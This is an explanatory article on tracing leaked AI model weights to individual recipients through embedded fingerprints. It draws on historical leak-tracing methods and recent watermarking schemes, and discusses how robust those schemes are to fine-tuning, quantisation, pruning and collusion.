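# Tracing leaked model weights with per-recipient fingerprints

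## What does it take to trace a leaked model to one recipient?

A recipient fingerprint is an identifier that an AI model's developer deliberately places in one recipient's copy, so each recipient gets a slightly different model. If a copy later turns up on a file-sharing site or inside a competitor's product, the developer reads the identifier and looks up who received that copy. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) presented its scheme as the first of this kind for neural networks. Other papers call these fingerprints unique or user-level watermarks.

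The developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. RAND, a US research institute, says they encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and the hardware to run them can use, alter and copy the model without needing anything more from the developer.

### Why copies leave the developer

Some developers keep their weights private and let customers query the model over the internet. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes an intermediate arrangement in which vetted researchers, but not the general public, get the weights. Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers in 2023, and the model leaked.

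Banks and government laboratories also want models close by, because they often cannot send sensitive data to somebody else's cloud. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models can now run inside customers' own data centres. The customer supplies the site, power and network connection, and Amazon's cloud division installs and operates the system. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user. The NNSA, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2025). OpenAI describes the installation as a shared resource for researchers across the agency's laboratories.

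Companies can also get weights under license. Microsoft plans to offer this for its MAI models, but licensees may run them only in Microsoft's own cloud, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026). Developers also give business partners early access to models. The French company Mistral did so with the model that became known as Miqu, and an employee of the partner put it online in January 2024 (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). In federated learning, several participants train one model jointly by exchanging model updates through a server, while keeping their data to themselves. Each participant normally holds the current weights during training, so each could leak them.

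Recipients' access to the model files varies widely. Amazon operates the machines in its customers' data centres, and Microsoft's licensees have to work inside Microsoft's cloud. A researcher or partner who downloads the files has direct access to them.

Once a copy is out, the developer cannot get it back. NTIA points out that a hosting site can take the weights down, but people who have already downloaded them can still share them by other means, including peer-to-peer networks that no single party controls. Gizmodo reported that when OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same reason for caution, saying that released weights "can't be pulled back". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by further training. All three were discussing deliberate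 publication, but the same applies to leaked weights. A fingerprint cannot undo the leak and can only help to establish its source.

### "Is this our model?" and "Whose copy is it?"

Most research on protecting models is about ownership, which is a separate question from which recipient leaked a model. A developer can often answer the ownership question without having marked the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by how its internal representations change from one layer to the next. It reports that the method still works after several kinds of alteration to the weights, and that the stored reference takes up less than 0.3 mebibytes.

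A method like this is of little use for tracing. It detects what all descendants of a model have in common, so it should give the same result for every recipient's copy. Its robustness is a drawback here, because a test built to ignore small changes in the weights will tend to ignore those that distinguish one copy from another.

A deliberately embedded mark has the same limitation if it is identical in every copy. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) distinguishes zero-bit from multi-bit marks. A detector can only determine whether a zero-bit mark is present. A multi-bit mark carries a message of *N* bits, so the detector has 2^*N* + 1 possible results: no mark, or one of 2^*N* messages. Tracing requires a multi-bit mark, and twenty bits would be enough to number about a million recipients if nobody altered or combined the copies.

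Xu and colleagues note that "model fingerprinting" once referred only to methods that leave the model untouched, but that researchers now also use it for embedded marks. A paper with "fingerprinting" in its title may therefore not be about tracing leaks to recipients.

Tracing also has to begin before the model is distributed, because if every recipient gets an identical file, nothing in the file can tell them apart. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lists a related drawback of embedded marks, which is that a developer cannot add them to a model that has already leaked. Methods like that of Tang and colleagues can still verify ownership after a leak, but they cannot identify which recipient leaked an identical copy.

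### From delivery to accusation

Suppose a developer has four recipients: a university laboratory, a bank, a hosting company and a startup. The developer first assigns each a codeword, the string of symbols that the fingerprint will carry. Two bits are enough to distinguish four recipients.

| Recipient | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 00 |
| Bank | 01 |
| Hosting company | 10 |
| Startup | 11 |

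Next, the developer writes each codeword into a separate copy of the model by slightly changing some of the weights. Chen and colleagues do this with a short extra round of training for each recipient, which rewards the model both for doing its normal task and for having weights that encode that recipient's codeword. The developer then records in a secret register which codeword went to which recipient, and delivers the copy. Without the register, the developer couldn't match a codeword read from a leaked model to a recipient.

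The next step comes when the developer finds a suspect model, which may be a file that anyone can download or an online service whose answers look suspiciously familiar. The developer can read the fingerprint from the leaked weights (white-box reading) or, without the weights, from the model's answers to queries (black-box reading). Black-box reading usually relies on triggers, which are chosen inputs that make a marked copy give a prearranged answer. For instance, *CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a code-writing model to answer certain secret inputs with a fixed string, which the developer can vary from user to user. It uses ten such inputs per model, in case some stop working.

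White-box reading can generally recover more information than black-box reading. Li and colleagues observe that black-box marks are less expressive and that researchers have mostly used them for yes-or-no detection. But white-box reading requires access to the suspect model's weights. *iSeal* (2025) argues that courts could not sensibly open a company's weights to anyone who claims to own them, because false claimants could use the procedure to steal models. This seems right when the suspect runs the model on a private server, but it matters much less when the leaked file is already public.

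The developer compares the string it has read with every codeword in the register and gives each recipient a score, such as the number of matching positions. If the string is 01, the bank scores two, the laboratory and the startup score one each, and the hosting company scores zero. Finally, the developer decides whether the best score is high enough to justify an accusation. Even a perfect score shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it, since an employee, a contractor or an intruder could have taken the bank's file.

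### How a copy changes, and what that does to the test

The string recovered from a leaked model will probably contain errors, because people alter weights for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data to adapt it to a task, which changes many of its weights. Pruning removes weights or sets the smallest ones to zero, so that the model needs less computation. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and alters every weight slightly. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. A leaker can use any of these methods to damage the string deliberately, but an honest recipient might use them too.

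Fine-tuning alone can sometimes erase a mark. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned marked copies of StarCoder2-7B, an open code-writing model, on a standard programming dataset. None of the marks survived in the version without protective measures, compared with 90% in the version with them.

In the four-recipient example, a single wrong bit turns the bank's 01 into the laboratory's 00 or the startup's 11, so the developer would accuse the wrong recipient. Real codewords therefore have to be longer, and the developer has to accept imperfect matches. The test then has two error rates. The false accusation rate is the probability of accusing a recipient whose copy was not used. The miss rate is the probability of accusing none of the guilty recipients.

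Suppose a developer gives each of 1,000 recipients a copy of the model marked with a random 64-bit codeword. One copy leaks, and processing has flipped each bit of its codeword with a probability of 10%. The string the developer reads from that copy differs from the original codeword in about six places on average, and from an innocent recipient's codeword in about 32. The developer names any recipient whose codeword differs from the string in no more than a set number of places.

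| Wrong bits tolerated | Chance that at least one innocent recipient matches | Chance that the guilty recipient escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 1 in 3.6 million | about 1 in 5 |
| 12 | about 1 in 4,400 | about 1 in 100 |
| 16 | about 1 in 26 | about 1 in 7,000 |

Tolerating 12 wrong bits looks like a reasonable compromise in this case. With a tolerance of 16, the developer could usually avoid a mistake by naming only the best match, since the guilty recipient will normally score higher than an innocent one. But this fails if the leak came from the developer's own unmarked copy, because any match would then be an innocent recipient.

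The threshold also depends on the number of recipients. Each additional codeword in the register is another chance of an accidental match, so a threshold that is safe for ten licensees may be too lax for ten thousand. Li and colleagues note a similar problem with yes-or-no marks: a developer can fairly easily ensure that the detector never misses an unaltered marked model, but cannot guarantee that it never reports a mark that is not there. The best a developer can do is estimate the probability of a false report and design the mark to keep it acceptably small.

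### What a scheme must deliver, and how two recipients can defeat it

A usable scheme has to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, supply enough distinct codewords, survive ordinary processing, resist recipients who work together and rarely accuse the innocent. These requirements are hard to meet together. Li and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between the length of the message, its ability to survive changes and the quality of the marked model. The obvious way to protect a bit is to spread it over many weights, but this soon uses up the available room. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits for repairing damaged ones, also take up room.

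Unlike proving ownership, tracing requires fingerprints that resist collusion, in which two or more recipients combine their copies to hide where the result came from. Comparing copies reveals nothing when they all carry the same mark, but it shows where the fingerprints are when the copies differ.

In the four-recipient example, suppose the bank (01) and the hosting company (10) compare their files. They do not know the code, but they can see that their copies differ in two places, which carry the first and second bits. They can keep either version in each place. If they take the first bit from the bank and the second from the hosting company, the result is 00, the laboratory's codeword. The opposite choice gives 11, the startup's. Either way, the developer finds a perfect match and accuses a recipient who had nothing to do with the leak. A stricter threshold would not help, because the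 codeword contains no wrong bits.

This reasoning relies on the marking assumption, which is that at each position colluders can output only a symbol found in one of their own copies. This limits what some pairs can do. For example, the laboratory (00) and the bank (01) cannot change the first bit because they share it, so they can produce only 00 or 01, and the accusation falls on one of them. But the developer cannot control which recipients collude.

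The colluders could also average their weights, which Chen and colleagues treat as the common form of the attack. If the bank's copy pushes a measurement towards 0 and the hosting company's copy pushes it equally far towards 1, the averaged model's measurement falls in between, and the developer may be unable to read either bit.

With two-bit codewords, the developer can't tell who made a mixed copy, because all four possible strings are in use and every mixture of two copies matches some recipient's codeword. Codes designed against collusion use much longer strings, chosen so that a mixture still resembles its makers' codewords more than anyone else's.

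## How have leaked films, documents and television keys been traced?

The idea of giving each recipient a slightly different copy is much older than machine learning. Spies, film studios and pay-television companies have all used it, and they ran into many of the problems AI developers now face, including recipients who compare their copies.

### Canary traps

In a canary trap, someone who suspects a leak gives each reader a differently worded version of the same document and waits to see which version gets out. Intelligence agencies already used the method, sometimes calling it a "barium meal test", when Tom Clancy coined the term "canary trap" in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*. In the novel, each summary paragraph of a secret report has six versions, and each of the 96 numbered copies contains its own mixture of them, out of more than a thousand possible mixtures. The report's author makes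 these paragraphs lurid to tempt reporters to quote them word for word.

Elon Musk has said that Tesla used this kind of trap to catch a leaker. In 2008 the Silicon Valley blog Valleywag published a letter from a Tesla insider, who wrote that the carmaker had only about $9 million in cash. NDTV reports that when a Twitter user asked in October 2022 how Tesla had caught the leaker, Musk replied that the company had sent everyone what looked like the same email, but that "each was actually coded with either one or two spaces between sentences".

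Each gap carries one bit, so *n* gaps can distinguish 2^*n* readers. The Intercept (2022) calculates that a nine-sentence email could have up to 512 versions, counting a gap after every sentence. Eight gaps would give only 256. Tesla reportedly had fewer than 400 employees at the time, so 512 versions were enough. But if Tesla had assigned 400 of the 512 patterns at random, a single wrong space would have turned one employee's pattern into a colleague's about 78% of the time.

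It is unclear whether Tesla caught the leaker this way, so the story illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it worked. The Intercept points out that in Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk, Musk instead retyped the letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a document of the same size. Other outlets reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier.

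Another of Musk's reported traps failed. According to a 2009 Gawker story that The Intercept cites, Musk sent each Tesla employee a slightly reworded email, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. Unlike spacing, wording survives when a leaker retypes the text. But Tesla's general counsel apparently forwarded one copy to the whole company. Employees could then compare it with their own copies to find the differences. They could also leak the forwarded version, which would have implicated the general counsel.

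### Marks that recipients do not know about

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots to every page that encodes the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Xerox and Canon developed the technique in the mid-1980s, and Xerox wanted it to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to counterfeit money. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide and barely visible. A printer may repeat the pattern around 150 times on an A4 sheet, so investigators can read it from a scrap of paper.

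The public learned of printer tracking dots only in 2004, when Dutch authorities used them to trace counterfeiters. In 2017 Reality Winner leaked a secret document from the US National Security Agency, and the published pages still carried the dots. Journalists and security experts have suggested that the dots helped to identify her.

Secrecy helps a mark survive because people rarely try to remove a mark they don't know about, but it does not last forever. In 2018, researchers at TU Dresden examined 106 printer models from 18 manufacturers, found four encoding schemes and released software that hides a printer's pattern by adding more yellow dots. A secret mark also cannot deter anyone. An AI developer must likewise choose between telling recipients that their copies are marked, which may discourage leaks, and keeping the mark secret, which may make it more likely to survive a leak.

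Unlike recipient fingerprints, printer dots identify the machine that printed a page, so an investigator still has to find out who was using the machine.

### Film screeners and the Caridi case

Film studios send preview copies called screeners to people who vote on awards. In autumn 2003 the major American studios, worried about piracy, agreed to stop sending them, then allowed marked videocassettes for Oscar voters only. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, asked its 5,803 eligible voters to sign a promise not to lend or copy the tapes. About 80% signed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Screener Ends Up on the Internet*.

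The hidden part of such a mark is a forensic watermark, a change to the picture or sound that viewers do not notice but that the studio can detect. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, describe an influential way of making one, called spread-spectrum watermarking. To embed one bit, the studio computes

**y** = **x** + *b***w**

Here **x** is the original content written as a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and **w** is a secret pattern of the same length. The bit *b* is either +1 or −1, so the studio adds the pattern for one value and subtracts it for the other. To read the bit, the studio can multiply each number in the leaked copy by the corresponding number in the pattern and add up the results. The picture's contributions to this total mostly cancel out, but the pattern's small contributions all have the same sign,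 which depends on the bit. The bit can therefore survive damage to many individual pixels.

In January 2004 the comedy *Something's Gotta Give* appeared online. A person familiar with the Academy's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the copy carried visible and hidden marks from a videocassette sent to the actor Carmine Caridi. The U.S. Department of Justice (2004) later announced that watermarks on seven Oscar-nominated films posted online all led to Caridi, who admitted sending screeners to Russell Sprague in Illinois. Sprague had digitised the VHS tapes and made DVDs from them, so the marks had survived a change of format. The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) adds that Caridi had been passing on about 60 films a year for at least three years.

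FBI agents arrested Sprague on 22 January 2004, and he pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement that April. The Academy's 42-member board voted unanimously to expel Caridi, as TV Tech reported in *Academy boots actor involved in screener controversy*. In November a federal judge ordered Caridi to pay Warner Bros. $300,000, the maximum of $150,000 for each of two films (Warner Bros., *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners*, 2004).

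The watermark showed only whose tapes had leaked. Investigators learned from Caridi's admission, and from the hundreds of screeners they seized at Sprague's home, how the tapes had reached Sprague. The later leak of a *Hateful Eight* screener was less straightforward.

Screeners kept leaking after the case. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-Oscar Piracy Is Escalating* (2005) reported that significantly more of them were online, including all five nominees for best picture. But this is not a fair test of deterrence, because some studios had left certain screeners unmarked, the Academy had stopped requiring the pledge, and the screeners were now DVDs, which made better pirate copies.

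### Two versions of every scene

A studio can mark a few thousand tapes one by one, but a streaming service with millions of viewers needs a cheaper method, and many services use A/B marking. *DASH-IF Forensic A/B Watermarking* (2023), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, describes how it works. Streaming services already deliver video in short segments. For A/B marking, the service prepares two versions of each segment, A and B, which look the same but carry a hidden 0 and a hidden 1 respectively. It assigns each viewer a secret pattern of As and Bs. Each time the viewer's device requests the next segment, the server sends the version that comes next in the pattern.

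A video service can give every viewer a unique copy of a film while storing only two versions, by choosing each segment from one version or the other. Laarhoven and de Weger (2013), in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*, note that about log₂ *n* segments are enough to find one pirate among *n* users. For a million viewers, that is 20 segments, or two minutes of pirated video if each segment lasts six seconds. A one-minute clip would contain ten segments, enough to narrow a million viewers down to about a thousand.

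This arithmetic holds only if the pirate uses a single account. A pirate with two accounts can switch between them from segment to segment. Barni and colleagues report that researchers had long regarded such attacks as purely theoretical, until companies that distribute live video found pirates blending differently marked streams of the same broadcast.

Two versions per segment cannot then identify the culprits with certainty, as Fiat and Tassa (2003) prove in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing*. Suppose there are two pirates and one innocent viewer. At least two of the three must receive the same version of each segment, and the pirates may happen to show that version every time. Any two of the three could then have made the pirate copy, and nothing in it shows which two did. In general, certainty against *p* pirates requires at least *p* + 1 versions of each segment. The codes of Boneh and Shaw and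 of Tardos, designed for pirates who pool their copies, therefore accept a small probability of error.

### Tracing decryption keys

A traditional pay television company broadcasts one encrypted signal to everybody, and each subscriber's decoder contains the keys to decrypt it. A dishonest subscriber can supply these keys to someone who builds pirate decoders. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed schemes for tracing such leaks. Each subscriber receives a different set of keys, so the keys in a pirate decoder identify a subscriber who supplied them. Researchers call this traitor tracing.

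The simplest scheme gives every subscriber a unique key, but Naor and Pinkas explain in *Threshold Traitor Tracing* why this may be impractical. The company encrypts each block of a programme, perhaps a minute long, under a new block key, which it must send to all subscribers in encrypted form. With a million subscribers, it would have to send a million encrypted copies of every block key. The schemes they describe give each subscriber a different selection of keys from a shared pool.

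A toy version uses 40 keys in 20 pairs. Each subscriber gets one key from every pair, which allows 2^20 selections, or about a million. The company splits each block key into 20 shares, all of which a decoder needs, and assigns each share to a pair. It sends each share twice, encrypted once under each key in that pair. Every subscriber can then recover all the shares, and the company sends 40 short values instead of a million. A pirate decoder also needs a key from every pair, so if one subscriber supplied them all, the selection identifies that subscriber, just as the pattern of A and B segments does in a video. Subscribers who mix their keys would defeat the toy version. Published schemes use larger pools of keys so that the company can identify at least one culprit, with high probability, as long as no more than a chosen number of subscribers took part.

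The company can test the captured decoder without opening it, by sending it signals and observing which ones it decrypts. If the picture disappears when the company corrupts the share encrypted under a particular key, the decoder must have been using that key. Black-box reading of a model's fingerprint works similarly.

After tracing a key, the company can exclude its owner from future broadcasts. Naor and Pinkas recommend repeating this until the pirate decoder no longer works. The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV remotely disabled doctored access cards in people's homes, although it did not trace keys to do so. On 21 January 2001 it sent a signal that put an endless loop into a part of the cards' memory that nobody could rewrite, according to an analysis cited by The Register (2001). But websites were soon advertising fixes, Next TV reported in *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*.

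Key tracing fails when a subscriber shares the decrypted programme instead of the keys, because the recording contains no keys and is the same for every subscriber. Naor and Pinkas left this problem aside because they thought running a pirate television station was too expensive and risky to be common, whereas keys were short and easy to pass on. Fiat and Tassa considered pirates who rebroadcast over the internet, and called this weakness the "Achilles' heel" of key tracing.

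A television company can trace a pirate by marking the video and changing the marks during the broadcast. It sends version A of a segment to half its subscribers and version B to the rest, then checks which version appears on the pirate channel. It splits the suspected half again for the next segment, and repeats this until one subscriber is left. This would expose a single pirate among a million subscribers after about 20 segments, and the company could disconnect that account while the programme was still running. Major broadcasters now use watermarks to cut off the source of live pirate streams immediately, according to Piracy Monitor's *Ultra HD Forum*.

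Encrypting model weights leaves the same gap. A recipient who decrypts the file to run the model on a computer they control can leak the decrypted weights. Those weights contain no trace of the key, so the developer has to put a mark in the weights to trace the leak.

### How weights compare

Weights have far more room for marks than these older media, though robust marks use up much of that room. Nine gaps in an email carry nine bits, and a two-hour film in six-second segments carries 1,200 bits of A/B marking, while large language models have billions of weights. People look at films but seldom at individual weights, so a developer mainly has to avoid changing how the model behaves.

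Changes made to a copy before its release are probably a bigger problem for tracing weights than for tracing films. Film pirates convert and compress their copies, but they want the result to look like the original. Fiat and Tassa remark that a film with 10% missing is not worth much. People who obtain a leaked model often fine-tune or quantise it, which may damage its fingerprint more than converting and compressing a film damages its watermark.

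Model weights are easy to blend. Copies of a model that differ only in small marks are lists of numbers in the same order, and the average of two such copies will usually still be a working model. By contrast, combining two decryption keys does not normally produce a third that works. Pirates can switch between two versions of a film from scene to scene, and they can average marked images pixel by pixel. *Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) proposes keeping averaged image marks readable by giving each recipient a direction in a high-dimensional space instead of a string of bits. If *K* recipients average their marks perfectly, the score that links each of them to the result falls to roughly 1/√*K*, or about a half for four recipients, while the scores of uninvolved recipients stay near zero.

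Television differs most sharply from model weights in what the owner can do after tracing a leak. A pirate decoder depends on future broadcasts, so a television company can disable it by revoking its keys. The company can also stop a live pirate stream by disconnecting the source. Leaked weights keep working, like a film on disc, which the studio marks once, before delivery. Fiat and Tassa write that in that situation legal action after the event is "the only recourse". A developer could also refuse to give the recipient any later models, much as expulsion from the Academy ended Caridi's supply of screeners, but this would not affect the copy already in circulation.

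## How can a recipient's identifier be written into the weights?

The simplest way to mark weights is to add a faint secret pattern and look for it in any leaked copy, as film studios do with movies. A developer can also train a model so that its weights encode a string of bits. Recent schemes for large language models combine parts of both methods.

### Adding a faint pattern

The developer uses a secret key to choose *d* of the model's weights. For each recipient, the developer generates a random pattern of *d* plus and minus signs, then raises each chosen weight by a small amount *a* if its sign is plus or lowers it by *a* if its sign is minus. The register stores each recipient's pattern, and the developer also keeps the original, unmarked weights.

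When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones. The remainder is one recipient's pattern plus any changes people made after delivery. Suppose the bank's pattern covers only four weights, *a* is 0.010, and someone fine-tuned the bank's copy slightly before it leaked.

| Original weight | Bank's sign | Bank's copy | Leaked copy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
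| 0.310 | + | 0.320 | 0.322 | +0.012 |
| −0.120 | − | −0.130 | −0.127 | −0.007 |
| 0.070 | − | 0.060 | 0.061 | −0.009 |
| −0.240 | + | −0.230 | −0.227 | +0.013 |

The developer then correlates the remainder with every pattern in the register, multiplying each value by the corresponding sign and adding the results. The bank's signs give 0.012 + 0.007 + 0.009 + 0.013 = 0.041. If the startup's signs are + + − −, they give 0.012 − 0.007 + 0.009 − 0.013 = 0.001. The bank's total is much higher, so the leaked copy is the bank's.

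Four weights are enough here only because the later changes are smaller than the pattern. In a real leak they may be many times larger, so the developer needs far more weights. Let *s* be the typical size of the later changes (their standard deviation). For the guilty recipient, the pattern contributes *a* at every marked weight, or *ad* in total. The later changes have no reason to follow the secret pattern, so they mostly cancel out, and their total is typically about *s*√*d*. Dividing the first total by the second gives the detection score:

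*z* = *ad* / (*s*√*d*) = *a*√*d* / *s*

If the later changes are 50 times as large as the pattern (*a*/*s* = 0.02) and the developer has marked a million weights, the guilty recipient's score is about 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Innocent recipients' scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and exceed 4.75 about once in a million times. The developer can therefore set the threshold at 4.75, well below the guilty recipient's score. Even if the later changes were four times as large, the guilty recipient would score about 5. In a model with seven billion weights, a million is only one in 7,000.

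With 1,000 recipients in the register, the threshold would have to rise to about 6 to keep the chance of accusing any innocent recipient at one in a million.

This false accusation rate holds however people altered the model, as long as the developer measures *s* from the remainder and nobody who altered the copy knew the innocent recipient's pattern. Under those conditions, the pattern's random signs are as likely to disagree with the remainder as to agree with it. A leaker can still raise the miss rate by changing the weights enough to push the guilty recipient's score below the threshold.

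*TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate pattern for each bit of a message, as film studios do, instead of one for each recipient. Its main test message has 152 bits, enough to give every recipient a different number. But for the same total change to the weights, more bits mean a weaker pattern for each. If the developer in the example spread that change over 64 bits, each bit's pattern would have an eighth of the amplitude and a score of 2.5 instead of 20. About 0.6% of the bits would then be read incorrectly, and *TATTOOED* adds an error-correcting code to fix such errors. For a thousand recipients, one pattern each is easier to detect, and checking them all takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

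This method requires the original weights. If the developer did not subtract them, they would count as noise, and if they were ten times as large as the later changes, the score would fall from 20 to about 2. The original weights also help when a leaker rearranges the model's neurons, which can scramble the marked positions without changing the outputs. Pagnotta and colleagues undo this by matching each neuron to the most similar one in the original model.

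The original weights must also stay secret, because a recipient who obtained them could subtract them from their own copy, see the pattern and remove it. Additive marking therefore does not suit a model that the developer has also published unmarked.

### Training the weights to spell out bits

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) introduced the first watermark for neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. It can be read without the original weights. They marked one layer of a small image classifier, condensing the layer into a list of numbers **w** and creating a secret table of random numbers **X**, with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each number in **w** by the corresponding number in that bit's row and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if this total, called a projection, is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

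Any model gives some string of bits when read this way, but an unmarked one gives a random string. To get the string they wanted, Uchida and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

*E* = *E*₀ + *λE*ᵣ

*E*₀ measures the model's errors on its normal task. *E*ᵣ is large when projections have the wrong sign and close to zero when they all have the right sign and a large magnitude. The constant *λ*, which they set to 0.01, determines how much the mark counts relative to the task. The approach works because many different sets of weights do the task about equally well, so training can find one that also encodes the string.

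Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into 576 numbers this way. The marked classifier mislabelled 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. All 256 bits survived fine-tuning. They also survived the removal of 65% of the layer's weights, and only two were wrong after 80% were removed. Uchida and colleagues also suggested giving each recipient its own mark through a short round of fine-tuning, as Chen and colleagues later did.

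The trained method can hold fewer bits than there are numbers in the layer it marks. When Uchida and colleagues put 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 numbers, the test error rose to 8.93%. An additive scheme with one pattern per recipient has no such fixed limit because the developer can keep generating random patterns, although a longer register requires a slightly higher threshold.

Additive marking also takes much less computation, because each copy needs only one addition per marked weight. The trained method needs a round of training for every recipient, which would be expensive for a large language model with hundreds of licensees, but it lets the developer read the mark with only the secret table and the register.

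At first, it was unclear whether a developer could embed an identifier without training. Uchida and colleagues also tried editing the finished weights directly. Small edits left 32% of the bits wrong, and edits large enough to make every bit correct raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%. In 2021, Li and colleagues still wrote that developers could not mark a network by modifying its weights directly, because the effect on its performance would be hard to estimate.

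Later experiments contradict this. Pagnotta and colleagues added their 152-bit mark to an already trained image classifier, and its accuracy went from 84.35% to 84.30%. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) added small random noise to a single layer of language models such as Llama3.1-8B, with essentially no loss of quality. Its mark is detected in the model's text, not its weights, but the experiment still shows that a large model tolerates this kind of change. The earlier attempt probably failed because Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into only 576 numbers, so each number had to change a lot. One layer of a large language model can spread the change over tens of millions of weights.

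### Two recent schemes for language models

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) keeps the projections but replaces the training with a short calculation. A secret key selects a group of weights for each bit and gives each weight a plus or minus sign. The bit is 1 if the group's signed sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the sum is not at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero, the method divides the shortfall equally among the group's editable weights. It writes each bit into several parts of the model, and when reading the bit, it gives more influence to the parts whose sums are further from zero.

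LineageMark needs neither the original weights nor any training. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues first spent about 12 minutes finding weights that matter to the model but are fairly insensitive to disturbance. A developer could presumably do this once for all recipients. Writing a mark then took 42 seconds, and reading it took 39. Zhang and colleagues designed LineageMark to credit successive contributors to a model, but a developer could also issue one key per recipient.

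*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a scheme in which the developer does the training in advance. It is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A recipient's codeword has 16 positions, each with one of four symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion codewords, or 32 bits. The developer trains 64 small weight updates, one for each symbol at each position. To make a recipient's copy, the developer adds the 16 updates for the symbols in that recipient's codeword, without further training.

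To read the codeword from the weights, the developer subtracts the original weights and calculates which mixture of the 64 updates best matches the difference. In unaltered copies, each update in the codeword had a share above 0.9998, and the others had about 0.0001. Liu and colleagues identified every copy correctly in tests with up to 10,000 licensees.

On average, marked copies kept 96.9% of the original accuracy across four tasks, and some scores went up. But one model's reading comprehension score fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, which a customer might well notice.

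### What survives processing

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) take a third approach in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*. They put the mark in the embedding layer, the table of numbers a language model uses to represent words and word fragments. They calculate the marked values from other weights in the model so that a particular product, which only the holder of the user's key can compute, is close to zero. They tested the method on models with two to eight billion weights.

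| Scheme | Largest model | Identifier | After quantisation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineageMark, by Zhang and colleagues | 1.3 billion weights | 32 bits | No errors at 8 bits per weight, up to 3 wrong bits at 4 | No errors after three rounds |
| PPMoE, by Liu and colleagues | 30 billion weights | 16 symbols (32 bits) | No errors at 3 bits per weight | At most 2% of symbols wrong, when read from the router's choices |
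| Embedding-layer mark, by Guo and colleagues | 8 billion weights | One key per user | All marks detected at 4 bits per weight, except 84% for the smallest model in the multi-user version | Reported as resistant |

Quantisation does little damage to the mark, even when the gaps between the permitted values are much larger than the mark itself. Suppose the pattern raises some weights by one hundredth of a gap. Most of them will round to the same value as before, but about one in a hundred lies close enough to a boundary to round up to the next value, a whole gap higher. The average rise over many weights is therefore still one hundredth of a gap. The rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.29 gaps, so a million marked weights would still give a score of about 35. This calculation assumes that the original weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, which is less realistic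 at two or three bits per weight, when there are only four or eight values.

Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it can be light or heavy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their models three times, on medical, legal or mathematical text, and added a new mark after each round. They recovered every bit of every mark. An older scheme, EmMark, did no better than guessing after the first round, with 44% to 53% of its bits correct.

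LineageMark fails gradually as the learning rate increases, which makes each training step move the weights further. Zhang and colleagues found no errors at a rate of 10⁻⁵, three wrong bits in 32 at 10⁻⁴ and seven at 10⁻². *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to fine-tune a model with seven billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to fall near the safe end of the range, though longer training can also damage the mark.

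The fine-tuning result for PPMoE is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues trained for only 300 steps of two examples each, far less than a company would use to adapt a model. They also read the codeword by running the model on secret triggers and observing which experts the router chose, so the result does not directly show how well the mark in the weights survived.

Pruning removes the pattern wherever it sets a weight to zero. The developer can leave those positions out, which reduces *d*. If a recipient pruned half of the marked weights, the score in the earlier example would fall from 20 to about 14. Heavy pruning usually makes the model useless before it erases the mark. Pagnotta and colleagues could still read their whole message after removing 99% of an image classifier's weights, but the classifier was already guessing at random when 75% had been removed.

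Zhang and colleagues found no errors in the marks after removing 40% of the weights at random. At 60%, two of the four marks were intact, one had a single wrong bit and one had five. Liu and colleagues recovered every codeword from the weights after removing up to half of the experts in the marked layers. But PPMoE stores its mark in the attention layers, which this kind of pruning left unchanged.

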